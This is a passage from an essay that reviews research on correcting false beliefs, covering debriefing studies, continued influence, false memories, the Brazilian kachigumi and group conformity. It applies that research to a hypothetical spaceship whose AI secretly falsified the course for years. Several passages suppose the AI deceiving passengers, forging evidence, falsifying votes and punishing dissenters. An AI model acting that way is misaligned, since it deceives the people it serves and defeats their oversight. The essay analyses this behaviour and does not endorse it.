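People's attachment to an AI system is much better documented. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which many users had talked to for over a year. Users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to company figures reported in The Decoder. But more than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep it, including some who considered themselves in a romantic relationship with it.

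*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protests. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that people may exaggerate grief in public. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts over eight months and found that users also questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Many of the protesters were therefore making ordinary customer complaints.

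Critics told attached users that the model's warmth was a product of its training. OpenAI had given this some support in spring 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and said that user feedback in training had probably added to the flattery. That explanation concerned one update, but user feedback likely played some part in the model's general manner too.

Some posts in Lai's collection read like replies to this argument. One user wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression and was "not just LLM, code to me". Another insisted that the connection between humans and AI was "not a bug" and "not a flaw" but a bond that mattered. Neither user disputes how the model came to be warm. They say it doesn't matter, which is a value judgment that a person can hold without getting any fact wrong. Neither Lai nor Wu tested whether explaining the training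 changed users' minds.

The protesters were therefore not rejecting good evidence of deception, but their protests suggest a different problem for the operator. A passenger might accept that the system falsified the map and still refuse to let anyone switch it off, because it kept her company through the year after her husband died.

How critics speak to such a person probably matters too. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's staff posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. Wu describes how remarks like this became part of the dispute. Lai found demands about users' rights in about half (16 of 31) of the posts that described the change in the most coercive terms, compared with about 15 percent of the other posts. The numbers are small and the link may not be causal. Still, an operator who shuts down the system before explaining why may end up arguing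 about his right to do so rather than about the star measurements.

### Stopping people who won't believe

Singapore's police have long struggled to convince victims that they are being scammed, according to Al Jazeera's *As scams soar, Singapore decides to protect victims from themselves*. The Protection from Scams Act 2025, which took effect on 1 July 2025, lets the police protect a victim's money without first convincing the victim.

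In Singapore, a police officer may order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the officer reasonably believes that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow to benefit one. The order must be necessary to protect the person, and the police may use it only after other ways of convincing them have failed. It blocks outgoing transfers, cash machine use and credit, normally at all seven of the country's major retail banks (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025).

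An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. They can use the time to gather more evidence or involve relatives. The person can ask the police for money to cover living costs and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Commissioner's decision is final.

The police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the ministry's answer to a parliamentary question, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because they judged the person no longer at risk. Two had run out after five extensions, and nine were still in force. The police had approved requests from ten of the 12 people for money for daily expenses. The orders can evidently hold back payments for months, but these figures include only one person who may have come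 to accept the truth.

Some members of parliament called the law intrusive, MyJoyOnline reports. The people it restricts have committed no crime and want to spend their own money. The police may also be wrong about them, and an appeal to the head of the police is a limited safeguard against that. A milder order might cap transfers and leave regular bills alone, but the minister told parliament that this would require major changes to the banks' systems and that the government had decided not to prioritise it.

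In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, others may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, a romance-scam victim wants to help a lover and doesn't want to enrich a criminal. But Mill added that when the danger is uncertain, others should warn the man and let him decide. The Singaporean victim has been warned, and she disputes that she is being scammed, which is the fact that would justify stopping her. The law in effect lets the police act on their own view of that dispute for up to six months.

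The operators might consider something similar, such as locking the food stores to enforce a longer ration plan before the passengers agree to it. They would have a justification that Singapore's police usually lack, because a passenger who eats too much now leaves less for everyone else. But the system could use the same reasoning to lock up the operator as a deluded man who endangers the ship, and no outside authority could decide between them.

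### How common is refusal?

The Australian letters can also support a more hopeful view, that most people respond to good evidence. In Western Australia, 72 percent of recipients stopped sending money to the five countries after a first letter. About 60 percent of those who received the ACCC's letters stopped for at least six weeks. In Singapore, the police sent text-message alerts to more than 14,200 likely victims in the first half of 2025, and Fintech News Singapore reports that this helped prevent S$145 million in losses. The Singapore police recorded 37,308 scam cases in 2025 but needed only a handful of restriction orders. Most members of r/changemyview also seem to have accepted that AI accounts had deceived them.

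WA ScamNet had no comparison group for the people who received letters. Some of them would have stopped paying anyway because they ran out of money or the scammer moved on, and others may have found a way to pay that the police weren't watching. The small number of restriction orders is weak evidence of how many victims refuse to believe a warning, because the police have to learn of a scam in time and try everything else first.

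Even so, the data fit the hopeful view better than Keene's. Most people who received a warning at least changed their behaviour, and half of those who received a second letter stopped for good. But those who hold out may suffer much of the harm. A policy essay from MAJU in Singapore argues that victims who ignore friends and family often lose the most, because long-running scams take larger sums.

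A refusal rate of 28 percent would mean 560 of the ship's two thousand passengers. The real number could easily be higher. The Australian letters came from authorities independent of the scammer and reached people one at a time, and most of those people had friends who had never believed the scammer's story. The passengers have no authority independent of the AI and few friends who never believed it.

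## What remains of a false belief after its correction is accepted?

Some passengers will accept the star measurements but may still think in ways that make sense only if the ship never turned. Psychologists have studied this problem for fifty years, partly because their own experiments cause it. Many of these experiments work only if participants believe something false, so the experimenters tell them about the deception afterwards, in a debriefing. A perfect debriefing would leave participants believing what they believed when they arrived.

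### False scores on a test

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reported two experiments with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. An experimenter then gave each participant a score unrelated to her answers. According to *Belief Perseverance*, a summary on the website Changing Minds, a third were told that they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24.

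The experimenter later explained that the scores were random and fixed in advance, and the participants understood and accepted this. But those given high false scores still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those given low ones. In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions of the participants.

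Some participants in the second experiment received a "process debriefing", which also discussed how an impression can outlast the evidence for it. Ross and colleagues found that this generally removed the false self-assessments. A likely reason is that people look for explanations of their scores. A woman who hears that she got 24 right may remember that her friends confide in her, and conclude that she reads people well. With a score of 10, she might have remembered misjudging a boyfriend instead. Her memory is still accurate after she learns that the score was random, so she also needs to know that she looked for memories that fit the score.

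Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether explaining a false finding makes belief in it last. They gave students the files of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The successful firefighter preferred risky choices in half the sets of files and cautious ones in the other half. The experimenters then admitted to most of the students that they had invented the files and did not know how risk-taking was related to success.

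In the second of their two experiments, 60 students estimated how often good and bad firefighters make risky choices. Among students who were not debriefed, those who had read about a successful risk-taker thought good firefighters made more risky choices than bad ones, by 54 percentage points. Those who had read about a successful cautious man thought good firefighters made fewer, by 57 points, which put the two groups 111 points apart. Debriefing reduced the gap to about 54 points, but only to 74 among students who had first written an explanation of the pattern. With ten students in each group, the effect of writing an explanation was not statistically significant on this measure alone, but it was when the team combined three measures.

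The explanations survived because they rested on facts that remained true even though the files were fictitious. A firefighter must sometimes take a risk to save someone from a burning building, and he must also avoid foolhardy risks. In interviews afterwards, every student could describe the debriefing accurately and none doubted it. One student who had seen the successful risk-taker warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

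Anderson and colleagues concede that keeping such a belief can be reasonable, since even an invented case can draw attention to a real cause. But the same procedure moved students' beliefs in opposite directions, so they can't all have moved closer to the truth.

### Naming the falsehood

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 439 students a video of a theft and then asked some of them misleading questions. One question implied that the thief took a camera, when he had taken a wallet, and another described a woman's grey jacket as red.

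In the ordinary debriefing, these students learned that the study had contained false information and why. A longer version also explained how memory errors arise and identified the camera as a false detail, but did not mention the jacket. About eight days later, the students answered questions about the video again. The table shows how many of those who had originally accepted a false detail still reported it.

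| Debriefing | Still said "camera" | Still said "red jacket" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Ordinary | 65% | 78% |
| Longer, naming only the camera | 18% | 74% |

The general lesson about memory had little or no effect on what the students remembered about the jacket. This is consistent with the success of process debriefing, because the women who judged suicide notes already knew which claim was false, namely their own score. The students who watched the video had no way of knowing which of their memories to doubt. An operator who announces that the system has deceived everyone "about many things" would likewise leave the passengers not knowing which of their beliefs to doubt.

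A debriefing can also have lasting benefits. *Fool me twice* (2020) followed up 630 people six months after they saw fabricated political news in an experiment. According to Greenspan and Loftus, people who had been deceived and debriefed in that experiment were less likely to fall for other fake stories.

### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. The other group read only that it was empty. Both groups remembered the messages about equally well, but the students who had read about the paint were more likely to use it to explain the fire. This is the continued influence effect, in which people who remember and accept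 a retraction still use the retracted information in their reasoning.

In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers to six questions. Those who had read about the paint gave an average of 21.7 of their 60 points to answers that involved it, compared with 15.8 in the other group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. The sample was small, and the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.29. In an earlier online version, Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers found no difference between the groups, but their comparison group also read about the paint, in a message saying it hadn't been there.

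Johnson and Seifert found that correcting a false account of a warehouse fire works better if the correction supplies another cause, such as arson. A reader who is told only that the closet said to hold paint was empty still has to explain the explosions. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes how people go back to the false information because their account of events is incomplete without it. They may also remember the paint without remembering, at that moment, that it was a mistake.

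A passenger who hears only that the map is wrong still wants to know when she will arrive, and eleven years is the only figure she has. A new course and a rough range of arrival dates would give her something to use instead. But the operator may not know why the system turned the ship. If he guesses at its motive, the passengers may keep relying on his guess after he withdraws it.

### When it is reasonable to keep some of the belief

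Some continued influence may be rational. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a closet like this one contains something flammable, and that the police are nine times as likely to make a given report if it is true as if it is false. The report of paint raises her estimate to 69 percent, and an equally reliable report that the closet was empty brings it back to 20 percent. Someone who read only the second report would end up at about 3 percent. People who read both reports should therefore differ from people who read only the second, even if everyone reasons perfectly, unless the second report also shows that the first was a mistake.

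If the reader trusts the correction less, so that it is only three times as likely if the closet was empty as if it wasn't, she should end at 43 percent. Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Madsen made a more general argument of this kind in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020). Participants also sometimes have good reason for distrust. Someone who has just learned that an experimenter misled her may suspect that the debriefing is part of another trick.

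Distrust of the correction doesn't explain why beliefs persisted in the firefighter experiments, though. The experimenters who told the students the files were fake had invented the files themselves, and the students believed the correction.

The operator would need to respond differently to these two situations. A passenger who thinks there is an 80 percent chance the ship turned is right to make some allowance for the old course, and more evidence would help her. A passenger who is certain the ship turned but still plans her daughter's wedding around the old arrival date needs a reminder.

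### How much usually remains

In experiments, little of a false belief's influence survives correction on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect, measured as a correlation, of −0.05, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

The average may overstate how well a correction would work on the ship. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, analysed 65 attempts at correction and found a moderate effect on belief, a correlation of 0.35. The effect was 0.48 for falsehoods that researchers had made up but only 0.14 for those already circulating in the real world. Before the experiment, most people have never thought about a made-up event, such as a fire in an imaginary warehouse, and they have little reason to care about its cause.

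Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the combined evidence. In an analysis of 75 studies of science misinformation, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín found that corrections had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) say their analysis combined several kinds of study, including work on belief perseverance, debunking and continued influence.

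Corrections can also wear off. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in four countries whose benefits were still detectable two weeks later, and COVID-19 fact-checks whose benefits disappeared within weeks. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders significantly extended the effect of corrections.

### Do corrections backfire?

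In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. In one of their experiments, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe the claim. This "backfire effect" became famous, and it would give an operator a good reason not to disclose the deception.

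Later research mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that the effect does not explain why political misperceptions last.

People can still hold a position more firmly after someone challenges their values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot used only factual information but framed it in terms of values opposed to the participants' positions, and some participants became more committed to the policy they had started with. The operator can therefore present his star measurements without much fear of strengthening belief in the map, but he should probably leave out his opinion of people who are fond of the system.

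### Repetition and memory

People tend to rate a statement as more truthful when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies of it with 31,184 participants. One explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* notes that people may also remember a claim but forget where they got it. Even people who know a subject well are vulnerable to repeated falsehoods about it, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025).

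A passenger who checks the map at three meals a day has seen the false course nearly 10,000 times in nine years. The operator has to mention the old arrival date at least once, because the passengers need to know exactly what was false. After that, he would do better to repeat the new date than to keep denying the old one.

False memories may be harder to correct than false statements, because a person who remembers an event seems to have her own evidence for it. A young passenger might "remember" a visit from her grandmother before departure, though she knows of it only from letters the system wrote.

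Aileen Oeberst and colleagues implanted memories of this kind in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021). The participants' parents helped the researchers choose plausible childhood events that had never happened. Interviewers asked the participants about these events and real ones in three sessions. By the third session, participants had false memories of 27 percent of the invented events after mild suggestion and 56 percent after strong suggestion.

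The team then tried to undo the false memories. An interviewer explained that a memory can come from an outside source, such as a family story. A new interviewer also explained that repeated questioning can create false memories. The rates fell to about 15 and 25 percent, roughly their level after the first session. A year later, after a full debriefing, the rate was 5 percent. The explanations had less effect on memories of real events. This is encouraging for the ship, where passengers who learn to doubt their memories could easily start doubting the true ones.

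A person can also stop believing a memory without losing it. In an experiment described by Greenspan and Loftus, interviewers led people to remember a childhood hot-air balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, more than half of those with a false memory retracted it. Another 38 percent no longer believed in the ride but still had some memory of it, and only one person still believed and remembered it. One participant accepted his father's word that there had been no ride, but said, "I really still have images of the balloon." An operator who hears a passenger describe such images shouldn't assume she has rejected the correction.

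### Harm from being told

Mills (1976), in *A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception*, warned that explaining the deception to participants may harm them unless the experimenter takes great care. People may learn something unpleasant about themselves. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, participants thought they were giving another person painful electric shocks. They later learned that the shocks were fake, but many also knew they had been willing to continue to the end. In Milgram's follow-up survey, 84 percent said they were glad to have taken part and about 1 percent were sorry, though the experiment had taken about an hour of their lives rather than nine years.

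The original deception can also leave distress that a retraction doesn't remove. In her doctoral thesis, Stefanie Miketta investigated whether false negative feedback continues to affect people's well-being after a debriefing. She notes that most debriefings only retract the false information, and that psychologists trust them on very little evidence.

The American Psychological Association requires researchers to explain a deception as soon as possible, correct any misconceptions and take reasonable steps to reduce any harm they learn of. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* tells researchers to ask first what the participant already suspects, then explain the deception gradually and considerately. An operator could spread that explanation over an evening but could not reasonably spread it over a year, because the passengers would be eating too much in the meantime.

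The association's ethics code also allows psychologists to delay or withhold the explanation when "scientific or humane values" justify it, if they take steps to reduce the risk of harm. Dr Francis in Ballard's story could have cited that clause. The clause gives the operators little support, since the passengers never agreed to take part in anything and can't plan for the ship's real course until they know it.

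### Beliefs built on the map

Most laboratory deceptions last minutes, and the longer ones last weeks, so no experiment shows what a debriefing would achieve after nine years. No ethics committee would approve a deception that long. There are reasons to expect more of the false belief to remain. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective when the false information came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions apply to the map. They also found that corrections work better when the original source delivers them, so a confession from the system could help the passengers revise their beliefs. The passengers also have a strong reason to keep correcting themselves, unlike students reading about a warehouse.

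Experiments also usually test one or two false beliefs, and the map has produced many more. Suppose a passenger accepts that the ship turned. She will probably revise her arrival date at once, because it came straight from the map. But years ago she chose to have her daughter trained to farm in the old destination's climate, for what seemed like separate reasons, and she may never connect that choice with the turn. And if she decided long ago that a neighbour was a crank because he questioned the course, she may still think he is unreliable but have forgotten why.

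The neighbour has some reason for hope. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on whether retracted misinformation about a person still affects how others see him. Together, the experiments showed no conclusive effect on how likeable people found him or on what they inferred about him, though a moderate effect on inferences remained possible. But the participants heard a retraction of a specific claim, while the passengers would have to remember why they stopped trusting the neighbour before anyone could correct that belief.

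The experiment with the camera and the jacket gives a rough idea of how many false beliefs could remain. Suppose a passenger has formed fifty false beliefs from the map, and the operators tell her that ten of them are false. If the rates from that experiment apply to her, which nobody has tested, she would keep about two of those ten and about thirty of the other forty. The operators could reduce the number by going through the ship's plans with the passengers and asking whether each plan depends on the old course and, if so, what should replace it.

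People may accept a correction and still not change their behaviour. *As a matter of fact, facts don’t always matter* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, concludes that corrections can debunk a claim but often have little effect on people's attitudes and intentions. The operators would therefore be safer changing the ration plan than waiting for two thousand people to work out that the old one no longer fits.

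## Why do groups hold on to a shared false belief?

A passenger who has begun to doubt the map still eats her meals with people who trust it. Their agreement feels like evidence, even though they all got the arrival date from the same system. Passengers who question the course also have a reputation as cranks, and she risks being seen as one if she disagrees. If she keeps quiet to avoid this, her neighbours will count her as another believer.

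Many Japanese immigrants in Brazil were in a similar position in 1945, when most of the people around them came to believe that Japan had won the Second World War.

### The immigrants who thought Japan had won

*Dirty Hearts*, Morais's history of the conflict that followed, puts the community at about 250,000 immigrants and Brazilian-born children. Many had always meant to go home. A government ban had shut down the Japanese-language newspapers in mid-1941, and most immigrants couldn't read Portuguese. According to the National Diet Library's *Kachigumi and Makegumi*, even those who could read it tended to dismiss the Brazilian papers as Allied propaganda. They trusted shortwave broadcasts from Japan, which people passed on by word of mouth, and it didn't occur to them that these might be propaganda too.

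On 14 August 1945, that trusted source itself announced that Japan had accepted the Allies' terms. The news stunned the immigrants, but many of them rejected it only later, when they began to call the defeat false propaganda. They asked why the emperor's edict had appeared in newspapers in Portuguese, and why Japan had sent no envoy to so many of its own people. Discover Nikkei's *Winners and losers* estimates that 70 to 80 percent of the immigrants believed in the victory. In an interview on the same site, a speaker recalls that those who accepted the defeat were mostly educated and knew Portuguese or English.

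In September a rumour spread that a Japanese warship was bringing a delegation, and families travelled from the countryside to the port of Santos to meet it. Swindlers sold believers old yen notes to use when they returned to Japan. A secret society called Shindō Renmei took over most of the community's communications, and its followers forged evidence of Japan's victory, including banknotes, a Philippine stamp and a speech in which the emperor urged his soldiers to fight on.

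Community leaders and several governments tried repeatedly to correct the belief.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1945 | Leaders circulated the emperor's edict and a message from the foreign minister, which had come through the Red Cross | Believers called them traitors, and the main organiser gave up his plan to visit the settlements in person |
| March 1946 | Newspapers and magazines arrived from Japan, five months after leaders had asked for them | The killings had begun nine days earlier |
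| June 1946 | The Swedish consulate distributed a message from Japan's prime minister | The attacks continued |
| July 1946 | The head of the state government met about 600 representatives of the believers | They would not listen |
| September to December 1946 | Relatives and friends in Japan sent postcards | The last killing took place on 10 January 1947 |

Extremists among the believers killed 23 people and injured 147. Some victims first found a note on the door telling them to wash their necks (New Statesman, 2008), though most of the killers used guns. On 2 June 1946 they killed Jinsaku Wakiyama, a retired Japanese army colonel. The extremists considered him a traitor because he accepted the defeat, even though a retired colonel might seem an ideal person to tell loyal subjects that the army had surrendered.

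The violence also makes it hard to know how many immigrants really believed in the victory. After the first killings, those who doubted it had a strong reason not to say so.

The postcards were probably the best evidence of Japan's defeat that anyone offered, because each came from somebody the recipient knew. Leaders had given the American consulate a list of 52 people, including jailed members of Shindō Renmei, with the addresses of their relatives and friends in Japan. Separately, the Japanese government asked radio listeners to write to anyone they knew in Brazil, and 572 postcards left Japan in September alone. The police were also arresting members of the society during these months, and a new Japanese-language newspaper that accepted the defeat appeared in January, so nobody can say how much the postcards contributed to the calm that followed.

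The divisions did not fully heal until the mid-1950s. A collection for war victims in Japan helped ease them. People who accepted the defeat started it in March 1947, and some believers supported it. A believer could give money for hungry people in Japan without announcing that he had been wrong about the war. Passengers might likewise agree to save food "in case of delay" before they are ready to say that the ship turned.

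The immigrants in Brazil could learn the truth from newspapers, consulates and eventually the post, and no single deceiver controlled what they heard. The ship's system, by contrast, could block the warnings and write the postcards itself.

### The soldier who waited for orders

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant and intelligence officer, went on fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, with three companions at first but alone by the end. By most accounts, he and his companions killed about thirty islanders.

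In his memoir, *No Surrender*, Onoda described how the men explained away one message after another. They studied a leaflet with a surrender order from their general and decided that the wording was wrong. When aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families, the men thought they were an unusually good American trick. When Onoda heard his brother calling to him through a loudspeaker, he concluded that the man was an impersonator.

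In 1974 a young traveller named Norio Suzuki found Onoda and asked him to come home. Onoda refused because he was still waiting for orders, but said he would stop if his former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, ordered him to. Suzuki went back to Japan with photographs, and the government sent a delegation that included Taniguchi. Onoda surrendered in Taniguchi's presence on 9 March, as Morais's translator recounts.

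An enemy could print leaflets cheaply, but could hardly produce a convincing impersonator of Taniguchi. Onoda's superiors had also promised to come back for him, so he would expect a visit from his commander if the message really came from his own side. Earlier search parties had chosen evidence that they themselves found convincing, but Suzuki learned whose word Onoda would accept and went to fetch that person. An operator could likewise ask a stubborn passenger whose word they would accept.

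Taniguchi brought authority as well as evidence, though, so Onoda could have obeyed him without believing that the war was over. By his own account, Onoda expected Taniguchi to whisper the real orders to him afterwards, and he understood that Japan had lost only when Taniguchi didn't. Onoda had also been alone since his last companion died in October 1972, so for almost a year and a half nobody had helped him explain the messages away.

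### The flood that never came

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous account of a group holding on to a refuted belief. It is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who claimed to receive messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

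No saucer came. Early on 21 December Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned the newspapers, and the most committed believed more firmly than ever. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance. They argued that believers had given up too much to admit a mistake, and that winning converts would reassure them.

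In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the three psychologists knew it. The group was already recruiting before the prophecy failed. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had published her prophecy in a magazine, and members had planned a book and spent a long session trying to win over five teenage boys. The group broke up soon after the failure. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither defend nor describe the prediction.

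The observers also strengthened the beliefs they had come to study. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then returned, said his doubts had gone, and watched her write the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer, Liz Williams, had told the group about a mystical dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin was impressed that Williams and a fellow observer, both sent by the same research team, had found their way to her. According to one of the researchers' notes, she accepted their stories as "independent confirmation".

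Kelly has strong evidence about the recruiting and the interference, but less about private belief. He found no record that Charles Laughead or his wife Lillian, Martin's most important followers, ever formally recanted, and he infers that they gave up the prophecy partly from their later silence about it. The historian Aaron Gulyas, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that Kelly concentrates on recruiting and pays too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly counts only belief in the specific prophecy, which is a fair test of the book, but the operator on the ship would also have to worry about the broader belief. Martin gave up a date but kept trusting the source that had supplied it, and a passenger could likewise give up the map but keep trusting the system.

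A defence of dissonance theory, *cognitive dissonance and journalism*, points out that Festinger never predicted that a refuted belief always stays strong or grows stronger. The 1956 book set out five conditions for this to happen, including that the believer has support from other believers.

Researchers have since studied other groups whose prophecies failed. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, cites work on a Baha'i group that lost members, conviction and enthusiasm, and on Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less successfully after failed predictions. In a 1999 review quoted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*, Lorne Dawson concluded that the results were mixed but that many groups do survive. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study, and that most of the groups in published cases collapsed anyway. He also argues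 that groups do better if their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on a leader's private revelations.

These cases, like the research on the backfire effect, suggest that refuting the map would not usually strengthen belief in it. But everyone aboard already accepts the map as an authority, and disappointed passengers can't leave the group as some of Martin's followers did.

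### Doubts that nobody mentions

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat among people who were secretly working for Asch and who all gave the same wrong answer aloud in 12 of 18 rounds. The students agreed with them in about 37 percent of those rounds, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. Around a quarter of the students never gave in. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023 and found a similar rate of 33 percent, which fell to 25 percent when they paid students for correct answers.

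Some of Asch's students told him afterwards that they had thought the majority must be right. Others said they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. When Asch let students write their answers privately, errors fell by about two thirds, which suggests that much of the agreement came from students who didn't believe the answers they gave. Errors also fell sharply when one other person broke with the majority, even if that person gave a different wrong answer. A passenger who says aloud that the map looks odd may therefore make it easier for others to admit their doubts, even if the passenger's reasons are mistaken.

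People who hide their doubts also mislead one another. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied this with about 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia, in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). In private, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only about 63 percent of the others in the room did. The researchers told half of the men the true figure, from which they learned only what other men thought about women working. Of these men, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of those who hadn't heard the figure.

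Passengers could learn about one another's doubts in a similar way, with a secret ballot on whether they trust the map. They would have to use paper and count the votes by hand in front of everyone, because the system could falsify an electronic result. The ballot could also backfire if 98 percent trust the map, because the doubters would learn that they are nearly alone.

### From private belief to common knowledge

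Suppose the operator slips a note with the star measurements under every door, and every passenger reads it and is convinced that the ship turned. But none of them knows whether her neighbours read the note or believed it, so a passenger who is afraid to speak first will still say nothing at breakfast.

If the operator reads the same note aloud in the dining hall, each passenger hears it and sees that the others hear it too. His accusation becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. But whether anyone believes him becomes common knowledge only if the passengers see one another's reactions, for example when twenty of them stand up.

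In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person's reaction. His example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to 100 passengers who all privately doubt the map. Each passenger has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before she will. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

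The passenger with threshold 0 speaks first. That is enough for the passenger with threshold 1, who speaks next. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the passenger with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

Now suppose the passenger with threshold 1 is slightly more timid and has a threshold of 2. The first passenger speaks, but nobody joins her because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. Let *F*(*n*) be the number of passengers whose threshold is *n* or less. Once *n* people have spoken, *F*(*n*) people are willing to speak, so the process stops as soon as *F*(*n*) = *n*. In the original group, *F*(*n*) is *n* + 1 for every *n* below 100, so the process doesn't stop before 100 people have spoken. In the altered group, *F*(1) is 1, so it stops after one person has spoken.

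An onlooker would think the original group was full of doubters and the altered group had only one, even though the groups differ by just one point in one person's threshold. A crowd's silence is therefore poor evidence of what its members think.

One possible remedy is for the operator to arrange a second speaker beforehand. Suppose a passenger whose threshold is 50 privately promises the operator that she will speak right after the first person. Once she does, two people have spoken, which is enough for both passengers with a threshold of 2. That makes four, and the chain continues until everyone in the hall has spoken, as before.

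### Telling people privately or publicly

A private conversation lets a passenger change her mind without others watching. The operator can answer her particular objections and ask what it would take for her to speak up. But if he convinces two thousand people one at a time and none of them mentions it, everyone in the dining hall will still appear to believe the system. Private talks also take time, and the system may hear of them and warn everyone about saboteurs before he finishes.

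A public announcement reaches everyone at once and lets people see who agrees, but it is risky. If the operator speaks and nobody responds, each passenger sees two thousand people apparently unmoved, and those who half believed him may decide that they were foolish. He would do better to convince some people in private first and make the announcement only when several have agreed to stand up with him. It would help if they sat at different tables, because real passengers notice the people near them, whereas in Granovetter's example everyone sees everyone else.

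The penalty for speaking matters as much as the number of speakers. The killers in Brazil raised many people's thresholds for speaking at once, without having to persuade anyone that Japan had won. The ship's system could do something similar by cutting the rations of the first few people who speak, and the operators could lower thresholds by promising to share their food with anyone it punishes.

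### How many people does it take?

The operator can't measure two thousand thresholds, but experimenters have tested how large a determined minority must be to change a group's behaviour. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues ran ten online groups with a total of 194 participants for *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). In each round, two members of a group looked at a photograph of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always typed the same alternative name.

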